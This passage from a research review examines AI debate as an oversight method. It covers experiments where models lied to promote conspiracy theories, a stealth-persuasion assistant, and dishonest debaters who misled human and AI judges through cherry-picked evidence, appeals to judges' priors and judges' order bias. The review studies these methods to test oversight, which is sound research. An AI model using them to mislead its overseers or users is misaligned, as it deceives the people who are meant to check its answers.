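Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did this with 3,996 Americans in four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. In all but one experiment, the researchers gave the model permission to lie. A fact-checking model judged 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

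| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

The results don't show a consistent advantage for the truth when models were free to lie. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary version promoted a conspiracy theory just as readily. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, and belief in it fell by 14 points.

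People who heard a model promote a theory also rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than did people who heard one debunk a theory, and they came away with more trust in AI. This may be partly because participants had chosen theories they found half plausible, so the first group heard their suspicions supported, while the second heard that they were wrong.

Debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promotion did, a difference that favours the truth but doesn't show in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard a debunking changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the theory promoted. A good debunking sometimes settled the question, while promotion more often left people thinking that the theory might have some truth to it. People were also more cautious about sharing the theory than about believing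 it. In the fourth experiment, debunking made them much less willing to share a post supporting the theory, but promotion made them only slightly more willing, even with models that had strongly raised their belief.

The instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o declined to promote the theory or drifted into arguing against it, but it was also less persuasive when it complied. Even in the conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion under this instruction raised belief by about 5 points. A model can mislead by picking out suspicious but true details and leaving out the context that explains them. The advocate in the courtroom example could mislead the juror in the same way.

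Corrections worked well. After the model without safeguards had promoted a theory, participants learned that it had misled them and had another conversation that rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Participants don't seem to have simply believed whatever they heard last, because correcting a model's false claims after a debunking left the debunking's effect in place.

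This is encouraging for debate, where the opponent has a strong incentive to provide such corrections. However, the researchers told the participants that the first model had deceived them, and that model could not reply. In a debate, nobody tells the judge who is being dishonest, and the dishonest debater can answer the correction or falsely "correct" something true.

Conspiracy theories are also an unusual sample of false claims. People have heard of the ones that spread, and participants picked theories they hadn't ruled out. An arbitrary falsehood, such as a wrong answer to a physics question, may be much harder to defend. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested questions more like these. People took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader, either human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for a right or a wrong answer. Claude was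 more persuasive than the humans in both cases. It made people's answers more accurate when it argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one, so the reward didn't protect them from being misled.

All of these persuaders worked without an opponent, as in consultancy, so the results don't test Irving and colleagues' central claim about refuting lies. They do suggest that a judge can't count on true arguments being more convincing on their own. If debate favours the truth, most of the advantage will have to come from the opponent.

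### From paid conversations to everyday use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic with a model that was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it.

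Some participants used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when the topic fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

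Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that just touches zero. The open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that stealth persuasion would shift support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

Much of the difference came from a lack of opportunity. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who did receive a persuasive conversation, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The messages were also weaker, with a typical 54 words on basic income per conversation compared with 212 in the open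 conversations. People still rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This is reassuring for people who fear mass persuasion. A company that wanted to shift public opinion secretly would have few opportunities, and arguing harder would make it easier to catch. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, so persuasion would probably be even harder in a heated election campaign. But they changed only the assistant's instructions, and a company could also train its model to persuade. An effect of 1 point can also matter in a close election.

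Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast within single conversations about policy. Models instructed to argue one side moved voters by more than 10 points compared with models without such instructions. The same models had no detectable effect when they talked about the issue normally.

These results are much less reassuring about a debate judge. The judge's job is to read the arguments, so the judge can't change the subject or lose interest, and the debaters always have a side to argue. This makes the judge much more like the participant in the open conversation than like someone asking a chatbot for help with a trip.

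Knowing that a debater wants to persuade may not help much either. Participants in the open conversation clearly recognised that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still shifted their views. In *Just the Facts*, warning participants beforehand made no detectable difference.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that the AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when people were contacted again five to ten months later. This drop matters a great deal for an election, but it doesn't help a debate judge, who decides as soon as the debate ends, before the effect has faded.

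However, the open conversation had only one persuader, while a debate judge hears two arguing for opposing answers. The 0.36 therefore indicates what one debater might achieve unopposed. Only experiments with actual debates can show how much of it remains after an equally capable opponent replies, and whether what remains favours the true answer.

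## Do more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth?

More persuasive debaters have led judges to more accurate verdicts in experiments where two equally skilled debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The benefit shrinks or disappears when the judge can see everything the debaters can. When one debater is more skilled than the other, judges tend to follow the more skilled debater, whichever side it is on.

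### Early experiments

The earliest tests found no benefit from arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them. The writers backed each argument with up to three passages from the story, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges, 194 online workers, had only 90 seconds with the story. On some questions they also saw the selected passages, and on others they saw both the passages and the arguments. The passages made judges more accurate, and they did best when they saw the passages without the arguments.

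The writers had worked separately, so neither side had answered the other. Later that year, the researchers added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports that this didn't help either. With only the passages, judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result, because two raters gave a sample of the arguments more than 7 out of 10 on average, and scored the arguments for right answers higher.

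But this was a demanding comparison, because judges could look at the story and, even without the arguments, had the passages that each side thought most useful. Michael and colleagues made the judge depend on the debaters by hiding the story completely, which created an information asymmetry, meaning that the debaters could see evidence the judge couldn't. The debaters, most of whom came from New York University's debate team, could quote short extracts, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. An average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

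Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the expert had no opponent. The difference was narrowly significant (*p* = 0.04). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. The humans were clearly better debaters, so greater skill seemed to raise accuracy in debate and lower it in consultancy. The evidence for this is weak, because neither change from GPT-4 to humans was significant on its own. GPT-4 also lied so clumsily that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

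### What went wrong when judges were wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates and consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes. A verdict could have more than one cause.

| Recorded cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
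| Dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after a single round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Rhetoric was the recorded cause of only 8% of the wrong verdicts in debate, or about two out of two dozen. Far more often, the honest debater had left out a useful passage or the judge had overlooked a good argument.

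This is more reassuring about eloquence than about tailoring. In 29% of the wrong verdicts, or about seven debates, the dishonest debater appealed to something the judge was already inclined to believe. A debater who tailors a case to the judge does much the same thing, and may do it in plain language. The researchers inferred the causes of the wrong verdicts from transcripts and feedback forms, which may not show what swayed a judge.

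### Making debaters more persuasive on purpose

Measuring the effect of debaters' skill requires varying it while keeping everything else the same. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) could do this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* because their debaters were language models. The researchers used the same collection of stories and again hid the text from the judge.

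Khan and colleagues' most successful way to make a debater more persuasive was best-of-*N*, which was much like the selection of replies in the 707-issue study. The debater drafted *N* arguments, usually 16, and another model picked the one it expected the judge to find most persuasive. This model hadn't read the story either, and it made its guess without records of people changing their minds. No step in the procedure uses the correct answer. They also had a model criticise a draft so that the debater could revise it, but this helped less.

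Each debate lasted three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. Consultants got 300 words, so the judge read about as much in consultancy as in debate. The limits were necessary because GPT-4-Turbo, the main model judge, preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Without a limit, a debater could have become more persuasive by padding its arguments.

The debaters also had a tool that checked their quotes. Whenever a debater put words in quotation marks, the tool searched the story for them and marked the quote as verified if it found an exact match, or unverified if it didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes, but model judges sometimes relied on unverified ones.

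With best-of-16 debaters, judges were right this often:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

People who judged debates did nearly as well as people in earlier research who had read the story. The results for human judges come from 47 questions and 21 judges, whom the researchers selected from a group of 30, so ordinary judges might do worse. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference. This surprised the researchers, because the judges could have used their questions to direct the debate toward whatever seemed unclear.

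### Why skill favoured the right answer

Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of optimisation. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess. If debaters *A* and *B* have ratings *E*(*A*) and *E*(*B*), then

*P*(*A* wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*(*B*) − *E*(*A*)) ÷ 400))

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, and an unoptimised Claude 2.1, a 2023 model from Anthropic, was set at zero. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude about 69% of the time. Debaters in each match argued both answers in turn, so none could earn a high rating just by being assigned the correct one.

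The researchers also calculated separate ratings for each debater when it defended right answers, *E*(right), and when it defended wrong ones, *E*(wrong). If two copies of the same debater argue against each other, the judge's accuracy should be

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*(wrong) − *E*(right)) ÷ 400))

Under this formula, greater persuasiveness needn't affect accuracy. If optimisation adds 100 points to both ratings, the gap between them stays the same, and so does accuracy. Accuracy rises only if the debater improves more when arguing for the right answer than when arguing for the wrong one. An accuracy of 76% requires a gap of about 200 points.

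In the tournament, the gap widened as debaters became more persuasive. The researchers then had copies of each debater argue over a different set of questions, and three different model judges were all more accurate with the higher-rated debaters. In consultancy, by contrast, optimisation helped consultants more when they were wrong, so the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive.

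The most likely reason the gap widened is that the judge could check the evidence. Suppose the juror in the courtroom example hasn't seen the laboratory's 300-page report on the well. A more skilful advocate for the family is more likely to find the page that records solvent in the water, but no amount of skill lets the plant's advocate quote a page that says the well is clean if no such page exists. A skilful advocate for the plant may find real sentences that sound reassuring out of context, but the family's advocate can then read out the next sentence.

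Khan and colleagues tested part of this explanation by changing what GPT-4-Turbo debaters could show a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge's accuracy fell when debaters could make arguments but not use the quote tool, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when debaters could present only quotes, so letting them explain the evidence in their own words helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

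This fits the early null results. Parrish and colleagues had also found that selected passages helped judges and that arguments about them did not. The later success with hidden texts doesn't really overturn the earlier failures, because in both cases judges seem to have benefited mainly from seeing the right passages. An opponent helps because it has a reason to produce the passages that the other side leaves out. In the human experiments, 74% of wrong verdicts in consultancy involved a judge who couldn't extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debate, the most common problem, at 67%, was that the honest debater chose quotes badly, which a more capable debater should do less often.

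The steady rise in accuracy with debater skill was found with model judges and may not hold for people. Khan and colleagues tested only two weaker debaters with human judges. Accuracy was lower with both than with GPT-4-Turbo, but the two produced very similar results even though model judges had rated them 139 points apart. People and models are apparently persuaded by different things, so a debater that learns to persuade a model judge doesn't necessarily become more persuasive to people.

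The debaters had also been through training that encourages honesty, and they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer. This tendency may explain some of the right answer's advantage. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because optimisation made the same kind of models relatively better at defending wrong answers in consultancy. If the tendency to concede were the only cause, optimisation should also have narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers in debate. Still, choosing the best of 16 drafts is mild optimisation compared with training a model to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train debaters to win, and found that judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy, on easy and hard questions alike.

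### When the judge can see everything

A supervisor often has all the relevant text and still can't tell whether an answer is right. For example, a judge may be able to read a piece of code without knowing whether it will run. A quote tool helps little in these cases, because it can confirm that a sentence appears in a document but not that an inference is valid.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of questions, including ones on mathematics, logic, science and images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and models of equal or lower ability judged. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. The researchers also had the judges answer alone. Compared with that, debate clearly helped only on the tasks with a text hidden from the judge, and gave a small advantage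 or none on the others.

Consultancy is easy to beat because it makes the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose its answer. Judges were then equally likely to believe it whether its answer was right or wrong. In debates where one side chose its answer and the other had to oppose it, judges accepted right answers slightly less often than with the consultant, but were much better at rejecting wrong ones. This matters in training because accepting a wrong answer means rewarding it.

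More persuasive debaters also led judges to more accurate verdicts in these experiments, though the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues found. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the effect was smaller partly because their judges were models, which developers train to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates.

By the end of 2024, debate had worked when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but results were mostly disappointing otherwise. Work from 2026 has replaced this division with a more specific one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge the whole problem, either a programming task or an abstract visual puzzle, along with a stronger model's proposed solution. The stronger model argued for its own solution, and a critic, another copy of that model, could agree or disagree, so neither had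 to defend a position it didn't hold. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, a form of consultancy, had no critic.

The experiments used five pairings of a debater with a weaker judge. The gains below are in points of macro-F1, the accuracy measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves rather than just summarising what others had said about it.

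| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

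Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The stronger model solved more of the problems than the judge in all five, so a general difference in ability doesn't explain why the results differed. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones only in the three pairings where debate helped. In the other two, the judges also did less checking of their own once they had seen a critique, and tended to report the disagreement as one more opinion.

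Where debate helped, judges improved mostly because they stopped accepting wrong solutions. Their scores ended up within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests that a critic can raise a judge to about its own level but not much higher. Elasky and colleagues also tested two independent consultants without a critic on the programming tasks, and this didn't close the gap.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read the later rebuttals reached the same verdict as judges who hadn't. Khan and colleagues similarly found that their model judges did best after only one or two rounds. This is awkward for debate, because the method's central claim is that a lie becomes harder to maintain as the exchange continues. However, the result applies to models that nobody has trained to debate, and the prospect of a rebuttal might still discourage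 a trained debater from lying.

The experiment covered only five pairings. In the two failures, the critic had no advantage and the judge also did less checking, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The gain in the first pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. Also, because the critics were free to agree with a correct solution, unlike a debater who has to oppose one, they mostly erred by approving wrong solutions and rarely by inventing faults.

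### When one advocate is better

In most experiments so far, the two sides were copies of one model or people of roughly similar ability. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, studied debaters of differing ability. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. A judge model then read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different models, and decided the case. The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups over 24,000 trials.

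The design separates persuasive skill from the merits. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side of each case, so strong legal positions helped all advocates equally on average. If judges responded only to the merits, each advocate would win about half the time.

All 20 set-ups favoured some advocates over others. Averaged over all the pairings, the more successful advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. A judge who tossed a coin would produce an average of about 54%, because the more successful advocate is whichever one happens to win more of the roughly 100 trials in a pairing. The least persuadable judges were therefore fairly close to chance. In each judge's most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. For judges that were large commercial models, the range was 66% to 79%.

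These cases have no agreed right answer, so nobody can say how often the judges were wrong. But a little arithmetic shows what such win rates would mean for questions that do have one. Suppose the stronger advocate defends the right answer half the time and wins a share *w* of all cases. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy when the stronger advocate is right, and *b* the accuracy when the stronger advocate is wrong. Then

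*w* = (*a* + 1 − *b*) ÷ 2

overall accuracy = (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2

Even if *a* is 100%, overall accuracy can't be higher than 1.5 − *w*. A judge who sides with the stronger advocate 90% of the time can be right in at most 60% of cases, and one who does so 66% of the time can be right in at most 84%. Judges may well be harder to sway on clear questions than on cases that divided appeal courts, so these limits don't necessarily apply to clear questions. But the limits show why debate needs evenly matched debaters. Two copies of one model are evenly matched as long as the right answer isn't much harder to argue for than the wrong one.

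Legal substance, and not just style, seems to have helped debaters win. In a separate test with four judges, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o argue against itself and gave one copy a summary of the legal arguments from the real case. That copy won 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the judge. When GPT-5.1 debated itself in the same test, the copy with the summary won 51% to 59% of the time. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own, but all eight favored the copy with the summary. The judges' idea of a good argument may not have matched a lawyer's. Two law graduates who compared arguments both preferred GPT-5.1 overall, as the model judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, while the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons.

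The experiment also showed that a judge can seem hard to persuade without holding firmly to its own opinion. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had one of the lowest persuadability scores when set to minimal reasoning. Yet it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, and in 82% when they showed it only an argument against its original view. It apparently couldn't identify the stronger argument, so its verdicts were close to random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, changed its verdict in 11% of cases after the swap, and in no more than 11% after a one-sided argument.

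More capable judges are not fully consistent either. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult comparisons, and that human judges were often inconsistent too. It is unknown whether human judges would resist a better advocate more successfully than models do. As Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?*, finding out would require experiments on real judges.

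### Conditions for skill to help

The clearest evidence that more persuasive debaters lead judges to more accurate answers comes from the experiments of Khan and colleagues, where two sides argued, the judge could check their evidence, and the debaters knew something the judge didn't. These three conditions are not equally well supported. The need for an opponent is the best established, because the same optimisation that raised accuracy in debate lowered it in consultancy. Support for the importance of checkable evidence comes largely from one test, in which GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge. Differences between tasks in Kenton's experiments support the need for superior knowledge, as do Elasky's five pairings. The 2026 work refined this last condition, finding that a debater has to be better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer and that being a stronger model in general isn't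 enough.

For most political questions, at least one of these conditions fails. A debater can quote a budget or a crime statistic, but can't cite a document that settles how much weight to give to liberty or fairness. A quotation also can't resolve the juror's distrust of government, because that distrust isn't a lack of knowledge.

The hidden-text experiments also limited the influence of judges' prior opinions. Michael and colleagues chose fictional stories partly so that judges couldn't guess the answers from what they already knew. In 91% of their debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so a debater would have had very little opportunity to appeal to what the judge already believed.

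## What happens when the judge already has a belief?

On average, debate still leads people to more accurate answers when they already have a belief about the subject. But it corrects only a minority of mistaken judges. In the most direct experiment, more than half of the people who started from a false general belief still gave the wrong answer after the debate. AI judges are less predictable, and debate makes some of them less accurate. In the experiments with people, the debaters didn't know what the judge believed, so the results don't show what happens when a debater tailors its case to the judge.

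### Mainstream and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong opinions. They surveyed 650 people in the US about it and picked 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. The judges assessed factual claims, such as that pregnant women with the virus are at greater risk of severe illness.

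GPT-4o played both debaters, or the single consultant. It could cite web pages, some accurate and some containing misinformation, but the judge saw only its arguments. Judges said whether the claim was true before and after three rounds, and could ask questions along the way. These are the shares of correct answers before and after:

| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
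| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics. Those figures are the gaps between debate and consultancy at the end. Debate itself improved both groups by about 7 points. The gap is wider for mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer gave it up 61% of the time when a consultant argued for a wrong one, compared with 39% for sceptics.

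Even without an opponent, consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. They persuaded 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong answer, while consultants arguing for a wrong answer persuaded 51% of those who had started with the right one. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, models free to lie promoted theories about as well as they debunked them. But a consultant who can talk half of the correct judges out of their answers is a poor source of training data.

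Debate mainly helped judges who were already right keep their answers. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was less effective at correcting judges who were confidently wrong. Among judges who were less than 40% confident in a wrong answer, 62% switched to the right one after a debate. Among those who were at least 70% confident, only 33% did. Consultancy corrected 42% of judges this confident, though the difference could easily be chance.

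Some of debate's lead over consultancy in this experiment may come from its judges being better and more practised. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then invited back 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully.

The other limitation, which matters more here, is that the judges had opinions about the subject, but those opinions didn't consistently favour the wrong answer. Mainstream and sceptical judges started with nearly the same accuracy, so being a sceptic hardly predicted getting a claim wrong. Mainstream beliefs can mislead people too. For example, someone convinced that masks work may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

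### When the belief points to the wrong answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, built this conflict into their questions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten subjects in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't developed supersonic aircraft, and then between two specific ones. In one specific pair, the true statement was that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the US funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will naturally prefer the false statement.

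Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each had to argue from the matching general belief, so the debater with the false statement had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers recorded the judges' beliefs but never shared them with the debaters.

The study involved 507 people in five experiments, and about half started from a false general belief. In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of 92 people on the specific statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate (*p* = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, the accuracy of 80 people did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

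The starting accuracy of 41.3% was below the 50% expected from guessing because, by design, about half of these judges held a belief that steered them toward the wrong answer. Accuracy could have risen because the debate confused people and they started guessing. The final accuracy of 57.6% (53 of 92 answers) isn't far above chance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%.

The pattern of switching is better evidence that debate helped. 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4 switched the other way. We would expect some imbalance because more judges started out wrong than right. But if the 23 who switched had been a random selection of the judges, we would expect only 13 or 14 to have switched to the right answer.

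Carro and colleagues also had two other groups read the same kind of debate and answer alone, before discussing it with other judges. Their gains were smaller, from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Adding all three groups together gives a steadier estimate, based on 324 people:

| Judge's general belief | Consultancy | Debate, main experiment | Debate, all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60% → 58% | 62% → 70% | 65% → 70% |
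| False | 38% → 34% | 20% → 44% | 28% → 44% |
| All | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% | 48% → 59% |

The combined gain is about 10 points, not 16, but the final accuracy of 59% is now clearly above chance (confidence interval roughly 53% to 64%). Judges were about 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, but the consultancy group had only 80 people, so a gap of that size could still be due to chance.

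People with a false general belief gained the most, largely because they had more wrong answers to correct. Debate corrected 33% of their wrong answers, compared with 38% for people with a true general belief. The false belief seems to have done more harm when people had already picked the right specific statement. Among those people, 28% of the ones with a false general belief abandoned the right statement after the debate, compared with 12% of the ones with a true general belief. Many of the 28% had probably been guessing, since their answer contradicted their general belief.

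If a debate changes someone's general belief, it should also improve their answers to other questions on the subject. A separate group of 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another. They were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the evidence is weak because the result was not reliably above chance.

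These judges also had little reason to defend their beliefs. The researchers chose subjects that most people know little about, because questions that divide people politically often have no agreed answer. Someone who wrongly thinks that no one has photographed a black hole probably has no loyalty to that view and doesn't belong to a group that shares it. The juror's distrust of government in the courtroom example is a different sort of belief. The beliefs in the COVID-19 experiment were more like the juror's, and debate corrected only a third of the judges who were confidently wrong.

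### AI judges that start with a belief

Developers would like to use AI judges because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Carro and colleagues tested several models that they considered weaker than the debater. Most of these models already knew the facts, so the researchers also gave them a true or false general belief in their instructions. This table gives accuracy before and after the debate:

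| Judge | No belief given | True belief given | False belief given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further toward whatever they had been told to believe. Their accuracy rose when the belief was true and fell when it was false, so their average accuracy hardly changed. This matches Irving and Askell's suspicion that debate would amplify a judge's existing tendencies, for better or worse. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate with either belief.

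It isn't clear that any of these models believed anything. Their instructions were to answer authentically from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept giving the wrong answer may just have given more weight to the first part. The column with no assigned belief avoids this problem. The only statistically significant change in that column was GPT-5.2's improvement. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, but the drop narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.068).

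Small open models had a more basic weakness, a bias toward whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right in 83% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and in 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. The order of the arguments affected these judges' decisions more than the content did, and a debater could exploit that without knowing anything about the judge's beliefs.

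Confidence was also less informative for AI judges than for people. Across two of the human debate groups, 61% of all final answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore discard hesitant human verdicts and train on the rest. AI judges were more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, whether or not those answers were right. AI judges assigned a false belief were less confident when they answered correctly, so discarding their hesitant verdicts would have removed the correct answers.

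### Adding more judges

A panel might cancel out some of the errors caused by individual judges' mistaken beliefs. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three, whose members never met, and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident voters, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (*p* = 0.028), the highest figure for human judges in the study.

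The 65.3% figure averages two very different results. Groups in which most members held a true general belief reached 86%, while groups in which most held a false one reached 44%. Voting helps when mistaken members are in the minority, but it can't correct an error that most of the panel shares. If developers recruited all their judges from one political camp, adding more judges would mostly repeat the camp's mistakes.

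Discussion among human judges did not measurably improve their accuracy. In the group that talked in a chat room after the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose by about 5 points. Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate.

The AI panels held a less welcome surprise. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers gave most of the panel one belief and the rest the opposite one. After the debate, the judges discussed the question for three rounds. These are the shares of judges with the minority belief who switched:

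| Panel | True-belief minority dropped the right answer | False-belief minority adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges, mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges, mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

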